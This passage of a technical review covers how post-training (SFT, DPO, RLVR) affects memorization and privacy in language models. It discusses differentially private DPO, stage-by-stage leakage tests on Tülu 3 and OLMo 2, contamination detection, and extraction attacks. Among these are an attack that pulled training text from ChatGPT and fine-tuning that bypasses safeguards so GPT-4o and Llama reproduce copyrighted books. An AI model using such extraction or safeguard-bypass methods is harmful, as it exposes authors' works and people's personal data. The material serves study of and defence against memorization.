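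The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation. Let $t$ be a preference example and $t'$ the same example with the choice reversed. A training procedure $M$ has $\epsilon$-preference privacy if, for every set of possible results $O$,

$$\Pr[M(t) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(t') \in O].$$

The odds an attacker assigns to either choice can change by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, whatever they see of the model, including checkpoints saved during training. An attacker who starts at 50% confidence can reach at most 62% with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 73% with $\epsilon = 1$.

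The method exploits the shape of the DPO loss. For a given prompt and pair of responses, the update to the weights always lies along one line, which the text alone determines. The human choice affects only how far the update goes along the line and in which direction. Write the update as a number $\psi$ between 0 and 1 multiplied by a fixed vector. Reversing the choice changes $\psi$ to $\psi - 1$. It is therefore enough to add randomness to that single number, while general methods add noise to billions of weights. Jiang and colleagues replace $\psi$ with

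$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^\epsilon - 1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^\epsilon}{e^\epsilon + 1}, \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^\epsilon - 1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\psi = 0.5$, the update is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. If the person had chosen the other response, the two probabilities would be swapped, so a single update is only weak evidence of the choice. The average update is still 0.5, and over many examples the errors tend to cancel and the model learns the general preference.

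Quality fell modestly at $\epsilon = 1$. On a public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ranked the preferred response higher in 63.6% of test pairs, compared with 64.8% after ordinary DPO. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the figure was 59.4%. The drop was larger for Pythia 2.8B, from 62.5% after ordinary DPO to 59.8% at $\epsilon = 1$ and 56.9% at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

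Protecting the text as well is much harder. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's update and adds noise to every weight. Jiang and colleagues applied it to the same Qwen model with $\epsilon = 16$, a very loose setting. Training took six times as long, and the model ranked only 55% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead generates artificial preference data under a privacy guarantee and runs DPO on that data. In a membership test modelled on PREMIA, with 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 others, the attack performed close to chance against the resulting models. Differentially private fine-tuning on the real pairs did not sufficiently stop the attack, which can happen even under a valid guarantee when $\epsilon$ is large.

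Private DPO does not stop a model from learning and repeating text in the preference data, such as a customer's address in a preferred response. It also does not protect anything the model memorized before DPO began. Its privacy guarantee covers one preference choice used once. The privacy loss adds up with each reuse, so three epochs at $\epsilon = 1$ give $\epsilon = 3$, which would let an attacker go from 50% to 95% confidence about that choice. The loss adds up in the same way when one person labels several pairs that reveal the same opinion.

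The SFT step that prepares a model for private DPO can increase the risk that the model reveals training text. Developers commonly run SFT on the preferred responses, which would reveal which responses people chose. Jiang and colleagues instead run SFT on both responses with equal weight. This hides which one the person preferred, but it also trains the model token by token on the rejected response, which the usual recipe leaves out of SFT.

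## Open models compared from stage to stage

Planting text in a pretraining run costs far more than planting it in a tuning set, so evidence about pretraining text comes mostly from open models. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each tuning stage, which lets researchers run the same tests on every checkpoint and see after which stage copying falls.

### From Llama 3.1 to Tülu 3

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (AI2) built Tülu 3 8B from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B by applying SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. While developing ParaPO, Chen and colleagues ran four tests on the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the finished model.

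Two of them are prefix tests. On web pages the model receives 64 tokens and writes the next 32, and on books it receives 200 and writes 50. A continuation counts as extracted if its ROUGE-L score against the original is above 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with theirs. "The cat lay on a mat" scores 0.67 against "The cat sat on the mat", because four of the six words match in order. This threshold is much looser than the usual near-verbatim ones, and the comparison has no matched control text, so some successes are probably good guesses rather than memorized text.

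In the creative writing test, the model writes stories, poems and speeches. The score is the share of 11-word sequences that also occur in the Pile, a public text collection from 2020 that stands in for Llama's unpublished training data. In the quotation test, the prompt is a request for the text of a named public-domain book or poem and includes none of that text. The model succeeds if the first 50 words of its answer score above 0.5.

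| Test | Llama 3.1 8B (base) | After SFT | After DPO and RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web excerpts continued | 33.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| Book excerpts continued | 16.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Overlap with the Pile in creative writing | 17.3% | 15.0% | 8.7% |
| Quotations given on request | 26.5% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

Most of the fall in the prefix tests came at SFT, which accounts for 11.3 of the 13.5 points lost on web pages and 14.2 of the 14.8 lost on books. The book score may have had little room to fall further. Qwen2.5 7B, an untuned base model from Alibaba, also scored 1.8% on these books, so that figure could be close to what a model gets by guessing. The web page score had plenty of room to fall, but DPO and RLVR together lowered it by only another 2.2 points. The last column combines these two stages, so it doesn't show how much of that drop came from preference optimization.

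Some of the drop at SFT may come from the prompt format. Chen and colleagues also ran these tests on the finished model with a system prompt, which normally requires the chat template. The tuned models therefore probably received each excerpt as a user's message, while the base model received it as raw text.

The quotation scores did not fall. The finished model recited 28% of the requested texts but continued only 1.2% of the book excerpts. This gap is hard to interpret because the two tests used different texts, and the opening of a famous book appears online in many copies. The quotation scores can be compared with one another because every checkpoint answered the same requests. Most of them are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a few hundred prompts at most, so the changes between stages may be noise. Still, a large loss of well-known text from the weights would have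 lowered these scores. Fewer continued excerpts and steady recitation are what one would expect if tuning mainly teaches the model to answer prompts instead of continuing them.

### Overlap in ordinary writing

In creative writing, by contrast, most of the drop in overlap came after SFT. The contrast is probably sharper than the table shows. The table lists 15.0% overlap for the SFT checkpoint, but Chen and colleagues also report scores for each of the three kinds of writing, and these average 16.7%. For the other two models, the averages match the table. If 16.7% is right, SFT reduced overlap by less than one percentage point and the later stages reduced it by eight.

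The results also varied by task. SFT slightly increased the overlap in stories, from 17.3% to 19.8%, and in speeches, from 22.3% to 23.3%, but cut it in poems from 12.4% to 7.1%. DPO and RLVR then lowered it to 7.5% in stories, 16.8% in speeches and 1.8% in poems. Five-word overlap stayed between 92% and 99% throughout. The finished model still uses common phrases, but it less often combines them in the same order as published text.

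This counts against the idea that sharpening makes a tuned model copy more in everyday use, at least for this recipe. But the Pile predates ChatGPT, so it contains almost nothing in the style of a modern chatbot. If DPO moved Tülu's prose towards that style, its overlap with the Pile would fall even if the model had started reusing long phrases from its tuning data.

An earlier study, *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite effect. It introduced the Creativity Index, which is higher when fewer of a text's word sequences appear elsewhere on the web. Across the models they tested, RLHF lowered the index by an average of 30.1% in novel writing, so the tuned models' prose overlapped more with existing text. Chen and colleagues used a version of the index on Tülu 3's stories and found that it fell from 0.378 for the base model to 0.352 after SFT, then rose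 to 0.488 for the finished model.

The disagreement could come from the models or from the reference text. Lu and colleagues tested an older generation of models, including LLaMA 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and searched 900 million web documents instead of the Pile. In either case, the index gives weight to short phrases, so a model can lower its score by writing clichés without reproducing any document. Lu and colleagues found that human writers scored 52.2% higher than the models for novels, but when they counted only matches of at least 11 words, the gap in originality between people and OLMo Instruct was 3.7 percentage points. Their result is good evidence that RLHF made those models' wording more conventional, but weaker evidence that it made them reveal more memorized text.

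### Requests instead of excerpts

Tülu 3's quotation scores suggest that prompting a chat model with an excerpt is a poor way to find out what it has memorized. *Alpaca against Vicuna*, by Kassem, Mireshghallah and colleagues, made that case earlier using Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, three models tuned from the original Llama. Their tuning consisted only of SFT, largely on example answers from ChatGPT and similar models, so the results concern SFT and not preference optimization.

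They took passages of 200, 300 and 500 tokens from five sources, gave a model the first third of each, and scored its output against the rest with ROUGE-L. They then replaced the first third with an instruction found by automated search. Another language model repeatedly rewrote the instruction, and the search kept the version whose answer came closest to the target passage. These are the average scores on books for the 7B Llama and for Alpaca, the same model after SFT.

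| Passage length | Llama, given the excerpt | Alpaca, given the excerpt | Alpaca, given the best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.225 | 0.153 | 0.247 |
| 300 tokens | 0.213 | 0.136 | 0.228 |
| 500 tokens | 0.184 | 0.104 | 0.189 |

The drop was largest for books, but Alpaca scored below Llama on the excerpt in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five sources at three lengths. With the best instruction, it scored above Llama in 14 of the 15. Anyone who ran only the prefix test would have concluded that SFT had reduced leakage. The size of the apparent reduction also depended on the tuning data. Vicuna, which was tuned on user-shared ChatGPT conversations, scored 0.212 on 200-token book passages, only slightly below Llama, and scored above Llama on scientific papers, 0.225 to 0.188.

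One objection is that the search built its first instruction from the whole passage, including the part the model was supposed to produce, and chose between candidate instructions by comparing their results with that part. Kassem and colleagues penalised instructions that shared wording with the target, and the overlap ended up no higher than that between an ordinary excerpt and its continuation. But an instruction can reveal names, events and their order without sharing much wording, and a model that writes about the right events will score higher even if the text was not in its training data.

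Two checks partly answer this. Instructions built from the first part of the passage alone worked about as well, so the search did not depend on a hidden summary of the answer. The method also scored 23.3 out of 100 on books from the training data and 16.7 on books from outside it. The 6.6-point difference is plausibly due to memorization, but the method can achieve most of the 23.3 points on unseen books.

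The comparison is also uneven because the search tried dozens of instructions per passage and kept the best, while Llama got one attempt with the excerpt. Keeping the best attempt raises the score even when the differences between attempts are luck. Kassem and colleagues did run a different, gradient-based prompt search on Llama, and it hardly improved on the excerpt. But they never gave the base model the instructions found by the first search, and they state that their findings do not imply that tuned models regurgitate more or are more vulnerable. The experiment does show that a low prefix score after SFT is poor evidence of forgetting, but with scores this low, it provides little evidence about word-for-word copying.

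### The OLMo 2 twins

Studies of model output do not settle whether tuning changes what information the weights store. Banaei and colleagues tested this directly with two nearly identical versions of OLMo 2 1B. AI2 trained this model on four trillion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, a stage called mid-training. To make one version, the researchers repeated mid-training with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the training chunks with their own documents. The other version was AI2's released model, which was not trained on those documents.

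The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Both members of a pair had the same kind of source, a similar length and a similar probability under the model before mid-training. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. For each document $d$, the researchers calculated a gain,

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d),$$

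where $L$ is the average log-probability per token. The effect of training on a document is its gain minus its partner's gain, averaged over all pairs.

The partner is needed because training on some papers makes other papers more likely too. The log-likelihood of scientific papers that neither model had trained on rose by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm), almost twice the effect of training on a particular paper once. Without the partners, most of the apparent memorization would have come from a general improvement at predicting scientific prose.

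Banaei and colleagues then trained both models with AI2's official SFT, DPO and RLVR recipe, using identical data, order and random seeds. They scored every checkpoint on raw text, so a chat template could not affect the comparison. The main results cover 4,832 pairs whose documents appeared nowhere in the earlier training data and went into mid-training only once. The AUROC compares the gains of training documents with those of held-out documents.

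| Checkpoint | Average effect, nats per token | Share of original effect | Spread between pairs (standard deviation) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.0309 | 0.767 |
| After SFT | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.0239 | 0.731 |
| After DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.0343 | 0.708 |
| After RLVR | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.0355 | 0.697 |

SFT weakened the average effect, DPO restored most of it, and RLVR left it almost unchanged. The checkpoint in the last row corresponds to AI2's released chat model. Detection got worse at every stage and ended with 74% of its original advantage over chance (0.197 of 0.267). It got worse at DPO even though the average effect grew by 28%, because the spread between pairs grew by 44%, which made individual documents harder to tell apart.

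Sharpening might explain part of this. It stretches differences in log-probability, so it would increase both the average effect and the spread. Banaei and colleagues did not test that explanation, and it doesn't account for the spread growing faster than the average effect. One possible reason is that DPO also changes the two models in slightly different ways.

The 89% is an average, and individual documents varied. The correlation between a pair's effect before tuning and its effect afterwards was 0.59 at SFT, 0.34 at DPO and 0.32 after RLVR. Tuning therefore changed which documents had the strongest effect, although measurement noise probably explains some of the weak correlation. The change also differed by document type. AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for Stack Exchange posts but rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737, for full scientific papers.

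Ordinary training erased far more than tuning did. Documents that the model saw in the first 4,000 updates of mid-training had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of that stage. The rest of mid-training covered much more text than the tuning recipe and began at a higher learning rate. The traces that remained when tuning began had also survived some forgetting already, so they may have been more durable.

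#### Likelihood is not extraction

None of these figures is an extraction rate. An effect of 0.0221 nats makes each token about 2% more probable, which makes a 50-token passage about three times more probable. If the model gives each token of an unfamiliar passage a probability of 10%, the whole passage has a probability of $10^{-50}$, and tripling that has no practical consequence. Even papers included 32 times in mid-training gained only about 0.73 nats per token before tuning. In the same example, that would raise the passage's probability to around $10^{-34}$, still far too low to extract it by sampling. The study shows that a trace of training on these documents persists, even though the model would almost certainly never recite them.

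Extracted text usually appeared many times in training, but there is less evidence about repeated text. When Banaei and colleagues pooled nearly all their documents, including those with several copies, the share of training documents they could identify at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7.3% before tuning to 9.1% after it. They attribute the rise to the repeated documents. This suggests that tuning doesn't make repeated text harder to identify, but the result comes from a single 1B model with one treated run, and they added the comparison across tuning stages after settling their original plan.

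Someone with only the finished chat model would see very little of this. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 membership tests on the tuned OLMo 2 models, from 1B to 32B parameters, matching training text with similar text from outside the training data. The best test averaged an AUROC of 0.68. Across the more effective tests, the average was 0.62 for web pages from pretraining and 0.50, which is chance, for academic papers.

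Low scores like these don't show that tuning removed the traces, because the tests were already weak before tuning. When Banaei and colleagues ran similar tests on their model at that stage, without comparing it with the twin, the scores were only 0.52 to 0.57. Text from the DPO stage also scored 0.50 in Shi and colleagues' experiments, while PREMIA reached 0.93 on some DPO data by comparing the tuned model with its SFT checkpoint.

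School mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset were the exception, at 0.88. AI2 put them in the mid-training data, and they were still easy to recognise after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They also appear in the RLVR data, so tuning may have reinforced them.

### Traces that reappear after tuning

Tuning can also make the effects of earlier training more visible. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining two versions of each of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. They inserted five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of programming problems, into the first two billion tokens for one version, and left them out of the other version's data.

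The contaminated models' accuracy on the test questions jumped and then fell, and by the end of pretraining they did about as well as the clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then tuned both versions on the benchmarks' training questions, which contained none of the test questions, using either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that here rewarded answers according to fixed rules. The contaminated versions again scored higher, by more than two percentage points in nearly every case and by four in the largest.

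These gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference between two models is uncertain by three to four points either way. The main evidence for an effect is that the gaps go in the same direction across models and methods. The tests also measure accuracy, not copying, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to reproduce it. After SFT, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the questions they had seen. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on similar new questions, so they had probably retained some skill as well.

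Conversely, a trace of contamination can become harder to detect while the benefit remains. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), including benchmark questions in the SFT data raised models' scores by an average of 8.82 percentage points more than clean SFT did. Existing detectors could spot the contamination at first, but further training with GRPO hid it. The paper rejects forgetting as the explanation, since a model that had forgotten the questions should score no better than one with clean SFT.

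RLVR barely changed detection in the OLMo 2 twins. That comparison used a twin that had gone through the same tuning, which cancels out many changes that would interfere with a detector working on one model. The contaminated text also entered during SFT instead of mid-training.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also compares a base model, Llama 3.2 1B, with its SFT and DPO versions, measuring leakage of personal details from fine-tuning text. On a synthetic dataset, SFT increased leakage of every kind of detail, and DPO then significantly reduced leakage of names and addresses compared with SFT. On a small set of pathology reports, SFT appeared to reduce leakage, perhaps because the base model had been producing plausible names and serial numbers by guesswork. The base model's score therefore can't reliably be treated as zero leakage,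 even for text it never trained on.

### Why output falls further than likelihood

The finished Tülu 3 continued 40% fewer web page excerpts than Llama 3.1 and over 90% fewer book excerpts. In the OLMo 2 twins, the average likelihood effect fell by only 11%. The two results are compatible, and more than one mechanism could explain the difference.

The simplest explanation is that a tuned model given an excerpt in a chat template rarely starts to continue it, and likelihood tests on raw text do not require it to. The effect also appears in large models. Liu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced almost nothing from books that its base version had extensively memorized.

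Small changes in probability can also end a long copy, because a model that departs from a passage at one token often continues in a different direction. Suppose tuning gives the model a fixed chance of departing at each token, and a copy passes Chen and colleagues' test if it survives for half the required length. A chance of about 2.5% per token would then produce the whole drop on web pages at SFT, while the drop on books would need about 8%. The web result could therefore come from modest changes to the weights, even if tuning did not teach the model to avoid continuing passages. That explanation is less convincing for books, where it seems more likely that the model responded to a 200-token excerpt in some other way, for instance by commenting on it.

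The texts also differ. Most of the OLMo 2 evidence comes from documents that appeared once in training and that the model could not recite even before tuning, while a prefix test gives a positive result mainly for text that appeared many times. An average effect in the first group is weak evidence of whether a passage in the second stays above the extraction threshold. Tuning could push some well-memorized passages below that threshold while leaving the average almost unchanged.

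Researchers could test this more directly with existing checkpoints by scoring the same web and book continuations as raw text under Llama 3.1, the SFT checkpoint and the finished Tülu 3. The scores would show whether SFT made the continuations less probable or mostly changed how the model responds to an excerpt.

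## Aligned models under extraction attempts and further fine-tuning

Companies that sell chatbots seldom release the intermediate checkpoints that made stage-by-stage comparisons possible for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so outsiders can test only the finished model. They learn most about its weights by getting it to produce text it normally would not.

### An early attack on ChatGPT

The first large demonstration of training data extraction from an aligned model targeted gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, in 2023. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), the later version of that work, reports that an older extraction method that works on base models mostly failed on ChatGPT. Of the 50 million tokens generated, 0.02% belonged to a copied passage. A new attack raised the rate about 150 times and recovered 27,171 distinct pieces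 of training text for $200. Both rates come from extraction attempts, so they don't measure how often people saw copied text in everyday conversations.

OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers merged four public training sets into a nine-terabyte corpus. They counted text as copied only if a run of at least 50 tokens appeared verbatim in it. They chose that length after finding that, apart from direct quotations, news articles too recent to be in the training sets shared no run longer than 25 tokens with the corpus. This method missed many copies. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, the 2023 version, reports that a manual web search on 494 outputs found 150 copies, compared with the 70 identified using the corpus. In a separate sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal information.

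The researchers then prompted ChatGPT and the non-conversational gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with the 1,000 longest recovered passages, each missing its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. The two models were probably fine-tuned differently, so the passages both reproduced most likely came from pretraining.

OpenAI has since blocked this attack. It did not work on GPT-4 and recovered only 23 documents from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these results are weak evidence about what the two models had memorized. When Nasr and colleagues briefly fine-tuned GPT-4 instead, the share of copied tokens in its output rose from 0.6% to between 4.8% and 11.4%, depending on the fine-tuning data.

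They also ran the fine-tuning experiment on Llama 2 70B, which has a public base version. Copied passages made up 4.11% of the base model's tokens. The chat version produced none in 1,000 responses, though its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% of responses. After fine-tuning, copied passages made up between 0.12% and 1.44% of tokens. As with *Alice*, fine-tuning only partly restored the copying, so chat tuning may have weakened some of the memorization.

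Later work tried to extract books rather than fragments. Liu and colleagues report that Ahmed and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of closed production models and extracted at least parts of copyrighted books after supplying some of each book's text.

### Measuring how much of a book comes out

Liu and colleagues prompted models with plot summaries instead of text from the book. They divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at about half its length, and fine-tuned models to turn the summaries back into the original excerpts. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from books that were not in the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 responses to each.

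The main measure is book memorization coverage (bmc@5), the percentage of a book's words that fall inside a run of five or more words that also appears in at least one response. A match counts wherever in the book it occurs, even if the summary described a different excerpt. Words in a five-word sequence that was already in the prompt do not count.

Suppose a novel contains the 20-word sentence "The old clock in the hall struck nine, and Martha put down her sewing to listen for the late carriage." One response includes the six-word run "the old clock in the hall" and another includes the five-word run "Martha put down her sewing", so coverage is 11 out of 20 words, or 55%. A response with "struck nine and Martha" adds nothing because four words is below the five-word minimum. If the summary had already contained "Martha put down her sewing", those five words would not count and coverage would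 be 30%.

Matches from separate responses can also combine into one block. If another response included "the hall struck nine and Martha", the covered words would form a block of 14, although no single response matched more than six in a row. The longest run within one response is therefore better evidence of recitation than the longest block.

Coverage accumulates over all of a model's responses, which at 100 per excerpt total roughly 100 times the length of the book. A passage counts the same whether it appears in one response or all 100, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of a typical response is copied.

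### GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36% across 81 books by 47 authors. No response matched more than 26 consecutive words.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage of the books averages about 45%. The average is 35% for the 30 books where the model was fine-tuned on other books by the same author, and 51% for the remaining 51, where it was fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami. The second group's average is probably higher because it includes more bestsellers, such as *Twilight* and *A Game of Thrones*. Across all the books, coverage was strongly correlated with the number of Goodreads ratings (0.70), as one would expect if popular books appear more often in pretraining data.

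The averages conceal large differences between books. These are GPT-4o's results on six of the books in the Murakami experiment.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run in one response, before | Longest run, after | Distinct runs over 20 words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 words | 467 words | 485 |
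| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words | 551 |
| *American Gods* | 7.3% | 49.4% | 16 words | 181 words | 90 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 15 words | 20 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words | 0 |

*American Gods* and *The Client* have almost the same coverage after fine-tuning, but the evidence of memorization is much stronger for *American Gods*. GPT-4o reproduced 181 consecutive words of *American Gods* and never more than 20 of *The Client*.

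Liu and colleagues obtained similar results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher between any two of the three models, probably because their training data overlaps. Some of Gemini's scores are lower because Google's output filter blocked responses it flagged as recitation and returned an empty reply with the book's title.

### Llama 3.1 405B at three stages

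GPT-4o's base model is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare its memorization with that of the finished model. Liu and colleagues compared memorization in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, both of which Meta released.

The base version's coverage reached up to 92.0%, with up to 2,680 consecutive words. The instruction-tuned version's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, but rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami's books. Coverage of two French novels fell and recovered in the same way, even though the fine-tuning text was entirely in English.

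This is the *Alice* experiment of Ma and colleagues with a larger model and books still under copyright. It has the same limitation, since the first drop combines a change in the weights with a change in how the model treats the prompt. The recovery is easier to interpret because the Murakami novels did not contain the test books. The highest score after fine-tuning was below the base version's highest, so here too tuning may have erased some text.

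### Why new learning does not explain the recovery

GPT-4o reproduced 425 consecutive words of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on novels by Murakami. That training could have taught the model a task and a style, but not Atwood's sentences.

To check whether the result was specific to Murakami, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. The coverage scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the Murakami training and differed by about 3% on average. Training on only 329 examples from Junot Díaz's other work was enough for GPT-4o to produce 59 distinct runs of more than 20 words from *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*.

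They then changed the kind of training text and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Training on 5,736 machine-written stories, the same number of examples as in the Murakami training, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. Learning to turn a summary into a story was therefore not enough by itself to make the models reproduce much of the novel.

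Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with pretraining data. Woolf's novels are almost certainly in that data, while the machine-written stories are not. One plausible mechanism is that the model can quickly lower its loss on a memorized excerpt by recalling it, so training on such excerpts strengthens recall in general. The model cannot lower its loss this way on a story it has never seen.

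This explanation is less certain than the conclusion that the books were already stored. The machine-written stories were absent from pretraining, but they also differ from published novels in style, and the comparison used only one test book. Fine-tuning on novels published after the models' training cutoffs would separate the effect of style from that of overlap. If it led the models to reproduce as much text as fine-tuning on Woolf's novels did, literary style would matter more than overlap.

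The same doubt does not apply to whether the models stored the Atwood passages, because neither explanation provides another source for 425 consecutive words. It is harder to establish which sources the models learned the books from. Liu and colleagues searched two web corpora, totaling more than eight trillion tokens, for the 50 longest runs from each book. On average, an exact search failed to find 61% of a book's runs, but a search that ignored capitals and punctuation failed to find only 26%. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in at least one of two well-known pirated collections. Whole pirated copies are therefore a likely source, though much of the text was also on ordinary websites.

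### Short matches and informative summaries

Most of the coverage comes from short matches, and some of these could be guesses, since many stock phrases are five to nine words long. Runs of that length made up 77% of the covered words in books by authors other than the training author and 90% in books by the training author. Runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6% of the covered words in the first group and 1.7% in the second, or roughly 3% and less than 1% of an average book.

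Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance in two ways. Comparing pairs of unrelated books directly gave an average of 0.9%. Comparing a book with a fine-tuned model's responses to summaries of an unrelated book gave an average of 11.1%. The second baseline is more appropriate because it accounts for the large amount of text the model writes.

The chance baseline of about 11% is also higher than the 7.36% that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, even though GPT-4o was given summaries of the right books. Stock phrases could therefore account for all of GPT-4o's original coverage. Fine-tuning probably raises the chance level, because a model that writes more like a novelist will share more phrases with any novel. The increase due to memorization is therefore better measured from about 11% than from 7%. By the same standard, the instruction-tuned Llama's lowest score is at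 chance level, while its highest, 24.5%, is about three standard deviations above it. Llama was probably still reproducing some memorized text, although the baseline comes from other models.

Neither baseline fully accounts for clues in the summaries. GPT-4o was instructed to name the characters and keep the original order of events, and its summaries contained on average 57% of the proper nouns in an excerpt. A model could use these clues to guess short phrases, such as a character's name followed by an obvious action. Removing five-word sequences already in the prompt does not prevent this. Testing the same models on summaries of books published after their training cutoffs would be the natural control, but all 81 test books were older.

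In a further check across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the overlap between a summary and its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match (between −0.03 and 0.09 on four measures of overlap). More detailed summaries did not lead to longer recitations. The check does not show how much the summaries contributed to the runs of five to nine words that make up most of the coverage.

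Guessing is not a plausible explanation for long runs. Even if the clues in a summary let a model guess each word of *The Hunger Games* with 90% probability, the chance of getting 467 words in a row would be $0.9^{467}$, or less than one in $10^{21}$, and would still be negligible after 100 attempts. Many long runs also came from parts of the book that the summary did not describe, including 40% of GPT-4o's distinct runs of more than 20 words. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in responses to 23 different summaries, so its wording can hardly have come from clues in any of them.

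The evidence of storage is therefore very strong for books like *Coraline*, where runs of at least 50 words cover 69% of the text, and weak for books like *Human Acts*. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". GPT-4o's results on *Coraline* contradict that statement in the technical sense of memorization, but whether the stored text is legally a copy is a separate question.

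### From determined attempts to ordinary use

These experiments measure what a determined person can extract. Someone trying to recover a whole novel with this method would need a fine-tuned model, a detailed summary of every few hundred words, and 100 responses to each summary. Liu and colleagues had the books when they wrote their summaries, so the method is better suited to showing that a model has stored a book than to obtaining a book one doesn't have. The tests of GPT-4o before fine-tuning are closer to ordinary use, and they produced no long copies.

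Specialised writing tools fall in between. A company might fine-tune a model on novels to expand outlines into scenes, which is close to the task in the experiment. Its customers could then receive copied text without seeking it. When the model reproduced a passage in response to a summary of a different passage, the text was usually related to that summary in meaning. Such passages were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen excerpts to rank among the tenth of the book most similar to the summary. A request for a new scene on a theme from those novels might therefore return existing text.

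It is unclear how often this would happen. Every prompt in the experiment described an existing book, but real customers would mostly ask for new stories. Coverage was also measured over 100 responses, so it doesn't show how often a single response would contain copied text. Estimating that rate would require sampling requests from such a tool and counting the responses that contain a long copied run.

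### Which part of tuning suppressed the text?

Liu and colleagues list RLHF, system prompts and output filters among the safeguards that fine-tuning bypasses, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of RLHF. GPT-4o had already been through all of OpenAI's tuning when they tested it. Meta used both SFT and DPO to make the instruction-tuned Llama, and the comparison includes no checkpoint between the two stages. Tülu 3 does have an intermediate checkpoint, and SFT accounted for most of its drop in continued excerpts.

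The comparison within the GPT-3.5 family has a similar problem. Both versions were instruction-tuned, and the conversational one also used a chat format. The gap between 3.5% and 75% could come from additional preference training, the format, or conversational examples in the conversational version's SFT data.

GPT-4o complied with the summary prompts and wrote new prose, so refusals cannot explain its low coverage on this task. Something in its tuning made it answer in different words, possibly SFT on newly written responses or raters' preference for its own style over text from a novel.

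The training that made the books extractable again was also supervised fine-tuning, so SFT can make memorized text either harder or easier to extract, depending on the examples. Neither set of fine-tuning experiments used RLHF or DPO for the final step, so they don't show whether preference training could also make memorized books extractable again.

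## Personal information in training data and in conversation

Researchers use "privacy leakage" both for personal details that a model recalls from its training data and for details that it repeats from the conversation.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same prompt to test whether models reveal personal information from training data and from the conversation. They fine-tuned models on invented job applications, each a few hundred words of notes, emails and interview transcript about one applicant. The task was to fill in the applicant's email address, phone number and postal address. In one version, the prompt includes the application, so the model only has to find and copy the details. The other version keeps only the applicant's name and ID, so the model can answer only from memory.

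A variant of the test shows that models can have one of the two abilities largely without the other. The model had to supply a "portal number", which was determined by six details in the application under a rule that the text never stated. When the rule was easy, models learned it within a few epochs and could work out the number for applicants they had never seen. At the checkpoint with the best validation loss, they had memorized almost none of the training applicants' numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, models failed on new applicants even when given the whole application, but they memorized more of the numbers they had trained on. These results show that a change in one ability is poor evidence of a change in the other, but all of the training was SFT, so they don't show how preference optimization affects either.

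### Repeating a detail from the prompt

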